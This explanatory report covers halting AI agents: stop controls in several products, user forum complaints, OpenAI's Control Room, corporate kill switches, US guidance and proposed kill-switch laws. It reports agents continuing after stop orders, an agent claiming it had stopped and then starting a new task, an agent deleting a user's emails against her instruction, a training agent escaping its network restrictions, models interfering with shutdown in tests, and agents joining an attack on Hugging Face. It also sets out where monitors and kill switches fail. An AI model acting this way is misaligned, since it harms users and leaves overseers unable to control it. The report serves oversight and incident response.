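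This makes sense for a user who just wants the browser back. But if the user stopped Spark because it had chosen the wrong restaurant, it may still book that restaurant in a browser the user isn't watching.

Switching off the computer can have the same result, since Spark may move an unfinished task to the remote browser. That browser doesn't share the user's Chrome logins, and the task stops if a website asks for a sign-in. But Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* (undated) explains that the remote browser saves sign-ins for later sessions. If the user has signed in to the restaurant's site there before, Spark may not need to ask them to sign in again.

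Spark can also work without a browser. When Google's office apps are connected, it can reply to emails, cancel calendar events and delete files, and stopping the browsing doesn't disconnect these apps. Google designs Spark to ask before it sends messages or modifies data.

The user can turn Spark off in its settings, which pauses all its tasks and schedules, but Gemini automatically resumes them when the user turns it back on. It's therefore important to also cancel the suspect task and pause any schedule that could start it again. Tasks already in progress run to the end even if the user cancels the paid subscription.

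Schedules need a separate check because Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once, and the user may be looking at only one. Google warns that users may not be able to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. Google also says on the same page that schedules won't run if the device is off. Given the warning, pausing the schedule is safer than relying on the device being off.

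### Background commands and second agents

Coding agents often run a command in the background while they do other work. In Claude Code, Esc stops the current response or tool call, and Claude keeps the work done so far. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* (undated) gives a separate shortcut for stopping background subagents, helper agents that work on part of the task. The user presses Ctrl+X and then Ctrl+K, and repeats this within three seconds to confirm. Background commands end when the user exits Claude Code.

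Other sessions can keep running after the window that started them closes. Anthropic's *Agent view* (undated) describes a screen that lists sessions working in the background. Esc stops the agent in a session's own window, but on this screen it only returns the user to the command line, and the sessions keep running.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also separates stopping the agent from stopping its background terminals. *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop* (undated), a change note in a copy of the Codex source code, explains that an interrupt ends the turn but leaves background terminals running. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* (undated), `/ps` lists these terminals and `/stop` ends them. A user in a hurry could easily mistake `/stop` for the way to interrupt the agent, which is Esc or Ctrl+C.

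A developer may want to keep a background command running, for example to correct the agent without shutting down the test website it is working on. But a user who suspects an attack has to stop both the agent and the command. Agents for everyday tasks may run code too, as Spark does on its remote computer.

A stopped turn can also start again because of a bug. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code (undated) list a fix for background sessions that stalled, restarted and ran a turn the user had cancelled with Esc. A second check a few minutes after a stop can catch a restart, even if the first check showed no activity.

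### When users say the stop button failed

The support forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has several user complaints about stopping the agent. Cursor's staff confirmed only parts of them.

In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a user of a late December 2025 version of Cursor repeatedly told the agent to stop, then pressed the stop and cancel buttons, but it kept restarting work in the terminal. A staff member noted that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then immediately begun a new task. The staff member called this a critical bug and suggested closing the terminal by hand or restarting Cursor. The problem didn't recur for that user after an update, but a later post reported that it kept happening in a January 2026 version.

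An agent's statement that it has stopped is only model output, like its statement that it has finished a task, so the user should check the terminal or the browser instead.

*Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped* describes a user's experience with a version from June 2026. The user reported that the agent kept changing files after a stop and sometimes committed code (saved the changes to the project's history). The user also reported deleting a file twice. The agent recreated it both times, and added it once more after the user archived the conversation.

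Staff replied that pressing Stop ends the turn, but a command already running can continue until it finishes. That could easily explain a late commit, but it is a weaker explanation for a file that came back three times, unless one long-running command kept writing it. According to Cursor's logs, the two requests the user identified had completed normally, so staff asked for a screen recording to see what had happened on the user's computer. They also said that other users had reported the same pattern.

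Staff advised this user to require approval for every terminal command, which prevents unapproved commands from running when the user stops the agent. The user objected that this didn't fix the underlying problem and asked for a reliable way to stop all activity at once. Approvals can prevent a late action, but they don't stop one that has already started.

Michael_McAlister, in *Can't stop agent*, described a cloud agent stuck in a loop of brief thinking and error messages. He couldn't stop it from the app or the browser, and when he tried to archive it, it disappeared and then came back. Staff agreed that something was preventing the stop. The agent seems to have done little beyond repeating its errors, but the case shows a weakness of cloud tasks. If the stop control fails, the user can't close the program as they could on their own computer, because only the vendor can shut down a computer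 in its data centre.

In *when i click stop it, does not stop as well*, the user chaeril reported a problem with the Codex desktop app similar to the complaints about Cursor. A reply pointed to existing bug reports, including one about cancelled tasks that continued in the background. These threads don't show how often a stop fails, because people whose stop button worked had no reason to post.

### The OpenClaw inbox

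Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw, mentioned earlier, shows how an agent can lose an instruction before it fails to obey a command to stop. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her exchanges about it. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material. By her account, the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

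Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the director twice told the agent to stop, in different words each time, but it carried on. She had to shut down all of its processes on her computer. Other users later told her that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop". If they were right, sending only that word might have worked, because the software would have acted on it without waiting for the model's response.

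Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake". An approval setting in the harness would have been better protection because compaction can't remove it.

The agent's explanation afterwards wasn't much help in finding the cause. When Yue reminded it of her rule and asked whether it remembered, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. This doesn't fit well with her view that compaction had erased the instruction, but the agent could have answered "yes" either way because her question repeated the rule. The agent then saved a new rule in its memory file. That rule should survive compaction, but it is still only an instruction to the model.

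Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation.

### Six checks after a stop

In most cases, this order works well:

1. Confirm that nothing is still running.
2. Save the record.
3. List what the agent sent, changed or bought.
4. Undo what can be undone.
5. End the agent's sessions and change any exposed credentials.
6. Decide whether to resume.

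The user should change the order if waiting would make the harm worse. For example, if a stranger may have the user's password, the user should change it before completing the list. If the agent can't be stopped, as in McAlister's case, the user can cut off its access by disconnecting its apps and ending its sessions on the websites themselves.

The table shows where to check that nothing is still running. The guides and forum advice it draws on are undated unless the table gives a date.

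| Product | What may continue | How to end or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark (August 2026) | The task, in a remote browser or another tool | Press Stop in the Spark text box, then pause related schedules |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | The task, after the user's devices are off | Open the conversation and check its progress |
| Claude Code | Subagents, background commands and other sessions | Use the subagent shortcut, exit Claude Code and check agent view |
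| Codex in the terminal | Background terminals | Interrupt the turn, then use `/ps` and `/stop` |
| Cursor | A command that is already executing | Close the terminal or restart Cursor |

**Saving the record** comes before any repair because repairs can destroy evidence. For example, turning Spark off deletes the data in its remote browser. Screenshots showing the chat, the page and the time are enough for now. A later section covers what a vendor needs in a report.

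Chrome's history marks the sites Gemini visited with an icon. The history probably won't include sites visited in the remote browser, which keeps its data separately. Spark's work panel lists the steps in a task and the files Gemini read or updated. In Claude Code, Ctrl+O opens a detailed transcript, which is useful because the normal view can reduce several actions to one line, such as "Called slack 3 times", without showing what the messages said.

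If the record is unclear, the user can ask Claude Code a side question about it with `/btw`. Claude answers from the existing conversation and can't read files or run commands, so asking can't set off another action, though the answer may be wrong.

**List what the agent did.** The most reliable places to look are those where its actions would have had an effect:

- the sent, archive and trash folders in the email account
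- orders, bookings and payments
- recently changed files and their sharing settings
- calendar events and invitations
- new email forwarding rules or changes to account security

The list should go back to the start of the task, because the agent may have gone wrong well before the user noticed. Codex's `/diff` command shows changed files, including new ones that the project's version history doesn't track yet, but it can't show emails the agent sent or purchases it made.

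**Some changes can be undone.** It makes sense to start with those that will soon become harder to reverse. An archived email can usually wait, but a deleted one may be lost when the mail service eventually empties its trash. The user can follow the link in Spark's confirmation to correct its changes in Google's office apps by hand. Pressing Esc twice in Claude Code lets the user restore earlier code, as do checkpoints in Cursor, but both methods restore only files.

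It's better to make repairs by hand than to ask the same agent, because an agent that misread the task may also misread the request to undo its changes.

**Ending sessions and changing exposed credentials.** After an ordinary mistake on a genuine site, signing the agent out is usually enough. OpenAI lets users clear the cloud browser's data for one site or all sites. Google's control for the remote browser deletes all saved data from past sessions, so the user will have to sign in to those sites again. Users who have let Gemini sign in with Google Password Manager can remove that permission site by site.

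After a suspected attack, clearing the agent's browser removes its copy of the login, but an attacker who has stolen another copy may still be able to use it. The user should choose "sign out of all devices" on the website, if it has that option, and then change the password from a browser the agent can't access. The email account should usually come first because anyone who controls it can often reset other passwords. Google also advises deleting the data on Spark's remote computer to protect against malicious software that an injected command may have installed.

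**Whether to resume**

An opinion article in Gulf News warns businesses that restarting before they have checked unfinished transactions could allow problems to continue. At home, too, an agent may repeat an action if the user resumes it before checking whether the action succeeded. Starting a new task with a corrected instruction is usually safer than resuming the old one, as long as the new task avoids any hostile page.

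### A payment already submitted

Suppose a user asks Spark to book a table for four on Friday at a restaurant that takes an £80 deposit. Spark should leave the payment to the user, which Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (undated) describes as one of its protections. But Google also warns that Gemini might buy something without permission. In this invented case, Spark chooses Saturday and pays with a card saved on the restaurant's site. The user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel a second after Spark clicks "Pay".

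If an agent has already sent a payment instruction, stopping the agent may not cancel it, as Gulf News points out with a hypothetical example. Someone still has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether it can be stopped.

The user should next click Stop in the Spark text box. Otherwise, Gemini may try to finish the booking another way. If it never received confirmation of the first payment, it could pay again, and the user would have spent £160 on deposits.

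The user then takes a screenshot of the payment page, including the amount and any reference number. It's safer to leave this page open without refreshing it, because a refresh can submit the form again. The user can check the booking on the restaurant's site in a new tab, and the payment in the bank's app.

| What the bank shows | What the restaurant shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | No booking | Check again later, because the payment may still be processing |
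| A pending charge | No booking | Ask the restaurant if it received the payment, and the bank if it can stop it |
| A pending or completed charge | A table on Saturday | Ask the restaurant to change the day or cancel |
| Two charges | One or two bookings | Ask the restaurant to refund the duplicate, and contact the bank if it refuses |
| A charge from an unknown company | No booking | Find out whether the restaurant uses that company, and call the bank immediately if it doesn't |

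Suppose the bank shows a pending charge and the restaurant has a table booked for Saturday. Cancelling would cost £20, so the user would get £60 back. The restaurant might move the booking to Friday without a fee, so it's worth asking before cancelling. If Friday is full, the user can cancel and keep the written confirmation until the refund arrives. How much the bank can help depends on the country and the payment method.

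If the site was the restaurant's own, the wrong date is probably an honest mistake. The user can sign the agent out of the site and remove the saved card, but has no particular reason to replace the card. If the site was fake, a stranger may have the card details, so the user should ask the bank to block the card, and should also change the password for any account the agent used there.

The user shouldn't resume the old task, even after sorting out the payment, because its history may still end with an unconfirmed attempt to pay. If the Saturday booking is gone and the user still needs a table, they could start a new task and ask Spark to list restaurants with a table for four on Friday, without booking or paying for anything. The user can then book the table themselves.

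## How organisations and vendors halt agents

When an agent needs to be stopped and the user can't reach the stop button, someone at the employer or the vendor has to end the task. For example, an employee might ask an agent to work through a folder of supplier invoices and then board a flight. An hour later, the agent might start emailing suppliers about a change of bank details.

### Who can cut off what

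An agent needs a running program, access to a model, and usually some logins and a network connection. Different people control these, and removing one can leave the rest in place.

| What someone cuts | Who can usually do it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The process, meaning the running harness | The employer's IT team on a work computer, or the vendor for a cloud task | Commands and other agents it started, and schedules that launch it again |
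| Access to the model | The vendor, or the employer if it controls the connection to the model | The harness and any command already running |
| Credentials | Whoever administers the account | The agent, through any other account it can use |
| Network access | The employer, on its own network | Work on local files, and any cloud task |

None of these can call back an action that is already under way. With the invoice agent, the mail account is the best place to start, because an administrator can block further messages there without knowing which computer the agent is on. The agent could still alter the invoices, so the IT team also has to find and end its process.

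Halting an agent is harder if it uses an employee's own login. Suspending the login locks the employee out too, and the records may not show which of them sent a message. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, with permissions only for its task. He also suggests credentials that expire. If a login lasts an hour and nothing renews it, a runaway agent loses that access within the hour even if nobody notices.

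It can also be unclear who has the authority to stop an agent. For agents built into business software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should decide. A vendor that shuts down a whole model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. The customer can be more selective, but can only stop agents it knows about. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-visibility company Evoke Security, considers a universal off switch nearly impossible today, though US lawmakers have proposed requiring shutdown controls. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep out other people's.

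A vendor can also halt a task without ending it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and let the user decide whether to continue. For the employee on the flight, a pause would hold back the emails until landing.

### How Control Room stops a research job

OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that stops jobs by cutting off access to the model, on 9 November 2026. It covers the computers where the company trains and tests its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

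Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* sets out the sequence:

1. When a research job starts, it requests an ID from Control Room.
2. The job sends this ID with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job.
4. After a stop order, the engine refuses the request. The refusal applies to every model and engine the job uses.

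The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of authorisations that OpenAI needs because of the volume of requests. An engine can presumably keep using a stored authorisation for a short time after the stop order. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The invented agent from earlier, which acted every 4 seconds, could take eight or nine more actions in 35 seconds.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers often change their jobs' code, while all research requests pass through a small number of these engines. The stop therefore works even when a job's code is broken. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running without further model output. Similarly, a computer-use agent's harness might stay open but get no new clicks to carry out.

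If Control Room fails or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it's working again. Engineers call this failing closed. At the time of the announcement, this safeguard applied to all research jobs that used OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to cover the remaining research jobs within days. However, a fault in Control Room also interrupts harmless research.

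The 35-second figure doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, and it doesn't apply to ChatGPT. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has other systems for taking down the models it serves to customers, and Diario TI notes that the company gave no times for those. Someone whose cloud task won't stop therefore can't expect it to be cut off within 35 seconds.

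The figure is based on OpenAI's own evidence. CIOL adds that the company hasn't published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped this way, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### From an alert to a stop order

In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's admission that this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

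OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's existing rule for serious alerts. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it raises an alert of the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that the agent is dangerous.

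The company has a separate 30-minute target for issuing an alert after its monitoring system first detects concerning activity. If both periods run to their limit and Control Room then takes 35 seconds to cut the agent off, the agent can keep running for just over an hour after that first detection. Those 35 seconds are less than 1% of the total, so eliminating them would barely help. Letting the monitoring system order the stop itself would shorten the delay more, and it can now do this through Control Room, depending on how serious the problem is.

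If the September alert had the highest priority, the rule called for a pause roughly two hours before the run ended. The confusion suggests that a time limit works only if staff know that it applies and who has to act on it.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever a newer model, Astra, uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This substantial increase may discourage vendors from monitoring every ordinary task as closely.

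### Blocking an agent at a gateway

Employers can't use Control Room, but security companies sell them kill switches. In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced one for Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring AI agents at work. An authorised administrator triggers the switch, which should terminate the agent, stop it from launching again on chosen computers and cut off its access to the company's network. The product records each action in an audit log.

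At launch, the product terminated agents at a gateway, a central server between the company's agents and the models they use. There, the product can inspect prompts and responses and enforce rules. If the gateway blocks an agent's traffic, the agent gets no further replies from the model and can't choose its next action. This only works if the agent's traffic goes through the gateway.

In its announcement, CrowdStrike promises to stop an agent where it runs, but termination will come "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (a device such as an employee's laptop). In a companion release, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that controls limited to the network can't stop an action, because the agent carries it out on the device, and that they miss agents that run a model locally. Both arguments seem to apply to the company's own switch until the endpoint version is ready.

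CrowdStrike (2026) also scheduled a tool that detects abnormal agent behaviour for release in the fourth quarter of the year. CrowdStrike (2026) later announced that it would bring the kill switch to OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a secure environment, and that it planned to monitor the agents' files and processes more closely.

| Function | Status in CrowdStrike's announcements |
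|---|---|
| Terminate an agent at the gateway | Available |
| Prevent a relaunch and cut off network access | Available |
| Pause or stop CrowdStrike's own agents mid-task | Available |
| Terminate other agents on the device | "Soon" |
| Detect abnormal behaviour that breaks no rule | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Monitor files and processes inside OpenShell | Planned |

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several competing products. Straiker's product can suspend one agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data. JetStream Security's can disable an agent without disrupting other AI work. Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

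An automatic trigger saves time but will also stop some tasks that would have succeeded. A kill switch with the false-alarm rate of Kumar and colleagues' monitor, for example, would end about 66 of every 1,000 such tasks. That may be acceptable for an agent that can make payments, but it would be a nuisance for one that sorts receipts.

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that stopping an agent is the easier part. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares a kill switch to a brake, since the driver still has to know when to press it. A security team has to work out which agent is responsible in time to prevent the damage, and afterwards prove what it did. Parnes works for another security company, so he isn't neutral, but his objection is sound. If forty agents share one mail account, the employer may notice the false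 bank details and still not know which agent to terminate. Delays can also come after detection, as in the September run at OpenAI, where the monitor found the problem fairly quickly.

### What the US guide recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. In the guide, "super intelligence" (SI) means highly capable AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

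The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describe the recommendations in more detail. The ones on halting and recovery come down to these steps:

1. Before the agent starts, limit its access to what the task needs, build ways to block, contain or terminate it quickly, and hold drills.
2. Set shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering.
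3. During an incident, collect evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. Preserve the model and its environment as far as the investigation requires.
4. Before restarting, check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work.
5. Resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

The agencies list evidence before shutdown, but they also want organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident, so organisations shouldn't delay a stop to follow the list's order. If the invoice agent is still emailing suppliers, the IT team should block the emails first and then copy the logs, without wiping the computer in between.

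The second step covers a failure that Control Room's fail-closed design may not catch. Control Room refuses requests when its own authorisation service goes down, but a monitor can fail while that service works normally, leaving the agent running unmonitored. An employer could reduce this risk by making the agent's permission to run depend on a regular signal from the monitor.

The fourth step is easy to skip when people are in a hurry to get back to work. If the IT team unplugged the computer to stop the invoice agent because the stop control had failed, the control is still broken. If the team restarts the agent before fixing the control, they will have the same problem the next time they need to stop it.

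The agencies' definition of an "SI control incident" excludes some cases in which an employer would want to stop an agent. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breach the operator's limits. National Law Review explains that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker directed them. The IT team should halt the invoice agent whether it followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's document or decided to send the emails without one, but only the second case could fall within the definition.

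In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guide for neglecting outside victims, as well as the identities and access tokens that agents use. The complaint about victims seems a little strong, since one of the guide's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. Still, a supplier who receives false bank details can't shut down somebody else's agent. An access token is data that proves a program has already signed in, and it can remain valid after the program ends, so an organisation that terminates an agent should also revoke its tokens.

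### Testing the stop with a drill

Organisations can test their shutdown controls before they need them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down and then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems.

An agent is halted only when it has stopped acting and its login no longer works. An idle agent with a working login could start again, and one that has lost its login may still be changing local files. A message from the agent that it has stopped does not establish either condition.

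Homeland Security Newswire also recommends that organisations test agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. About 700 OpenAI agents showed this in July when they took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale in an office where one agent reads invoices, another updates the accounts and a third emails suppliers. If an administrator stops the first agent after it has passed twelve invoices to the others, it halts immediately but they carry on. The first agent would pass a test on its own, even though the team as a whole did not stop.

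A drill for these three agents could use fake invoices and a test mailbox. While all three are working, the administrator orders them to stop and then checks the following:

| Check | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Running programs | No agent, helper or background command is active |
| Requests to the model | The gateway or vendor refuses them |
| Logins and tokens | The test accounts reject them |
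| Mailbox and accounts | No new messages or changes after the time limit |
| Next scheduled start | Nothing launches |

The definition of the drill doesn't include a time limit, so the company has to choose one. The limit should depend on how much damage the agents can do before they stop. If the third agent sends an email every 10 seconds, it will send three or four more if stopping it takes 35 seconds, and 60 more if it takes 10 minutes.

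Homeland Security Newswire advises against giving agents any system access until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. Taken literally, this would make the drill impossible, because the drill needs agents with access that can be removed. Test accounts solve the problem as long as they work like the real ones. The company should also repeat the drill after it adds an agent, changes a login or updates the harness, because something that stopped last time could keep running after any of these changes.

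Organisations should hold at least one drill without the employee who set up the agents. It may reveal that the remaining staff don't know where an agent runs, which account it uses or who is allowed to stop it.

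## What laws and terms of use say about stopping an agent

The drills and shutdown practices in the last section are voluntary. Few binding rules cover stopping an AI system, and those that exist or have been proposed mostly concern high-risk uses or the largest models. If an agent books the wrong table, the vendor's terms are more likely to apply, and they make the user responsible for what the agent did.

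### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Under paragraph 4(e), the person overseeing it must be able to intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in this control or specify what the customer must set up. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system has a working stop button but nobody on the night shift is allowed to press it, the deployer has not met its obligations, though the provider may have met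 its own.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

An ordinary consumer agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, because that depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include booking tables or comparing prices. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the deployer's duties. But the same agent can become high-risk at work. If a company uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, which the vendor never intended, the company may take on the provider's duties, including the duty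 to supply a stop control.

Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that requirements like Article 14 rarely specify who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A safe state is especially hard to define for a computer-use agent, because stopping it promptly can leave a task half done, as with the half-moved restaurant booking earlier.

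### Shutdown powers proposed in the United States

The US has no dedicated law for halting AI systems, but a government order based on export controls has already led a company to withdraw two models. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the public users of Fable 5. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method that had been shown to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

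The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, would create such a process. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

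- stop the model's output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and no answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

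Unintended conduct counts as a covered incident only if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down counts even if it causes no harm, and so does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that last category could include a hijacked agent that forwards one person's email. In practice, the proportionality requirement should prevent anyone from shutting down a whole model over such a case. The US agencies' October guide defines an incident more narrowly and leaves out actions caused by prompt injection.

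The bill would let the company or the Secretary suspend a single account, which might have helped Michael_McAlister, whose cloud agent wouldn't stop. It wouldn't give users a way to stop an agent themselves.

The bill also might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, while the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. A court might decide that the test ended once the agents reached another company's servers, but the bill's text doesn't settle this.

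In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed seems justified. OpenAI's own staff needed about two and a half hours to end a run in September, and a Secretary who first has to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence would probably take longer. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability could still be useful, because the company could use it without waiting for an order.

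On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

A simpler proposal in the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the US and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that an open-ended rule would apply to ordinary software, such as a tool that helps doctors with prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The bill could still pass through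 the normal procedure.

Neither bill deals specifically with agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September, comes closer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would ask NIST to write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The sponsors had not formally introduced it by mid-September.

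### California's emergency shutoff

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety on 18 September. The order told officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff and make recommendations by 16 November, but it did not mandate a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

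The recommendations go further than the order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independently verified shutdown plans for companies and a state power to require an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

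UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, lists the conditions for a shutdown order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. Lieu's bill has no such rule on when an order ends. A company could ask a court to suspend a Californian order, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

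None of this is law. State legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and any that pass will probably go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

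Perez also tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no one stopped the system.

The analysis identified what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one. For informational, economic and societal harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, such as a lack of authority to order a halt. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly a lack of technical ability to stop the system. The second result fits the earlier cases in which a stop button failed or left a command running. It suggests that a new legal power to order a stop would do little to stop agents unless someone first builds working controls.

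The 80% figure may overstate how often people fail to stop an AI system, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out most of the successful stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems create 1,000 dangerous situations. People halt 600 of them before harm occurs, so nobody records them. People eventually stop 80 of the other 400. The records then show no stop in 320 of 400 incidents, or 80%, although people failed to stop the system in only 32% of the dangerous situations.

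Excluding nearly 190 incidents matters less. The share without a stop would still be about 69% of the original 1,400 if someone had stopped the system in every excluded incident, and about 83% if nobody had.

The reliability of the coding is harder to judge. Perez fixed the protocol in advance, so he couldn't adjust it to get a result he liked, and he used models from two laboratories, which reduces the chance that one model's quirks decided the outcome. But two models can agree and both be wrong, especially if they work from the same incomplete account. A news story about a harmful chatbot may omit that the company switched it off the next day. Whether anyone stopped a system is a question of fact, but deciding whether someone could have stopped it, and what prevented them, requires a judgement about events that didn't happen. The findings on what was missing are therefore less certain than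 the 80%. People with access to fuller records could recode a sample to check both.

The incidents also cover AI harms of every kind, so they don't show how often someone at a screen fails to stop a computer-use agent in time.

Perez's survey of the law depends less on such judgements. He examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again. This count gives a major statute and a minor guideline equal weight, so it gives little indication of how many systems the seven apply to.

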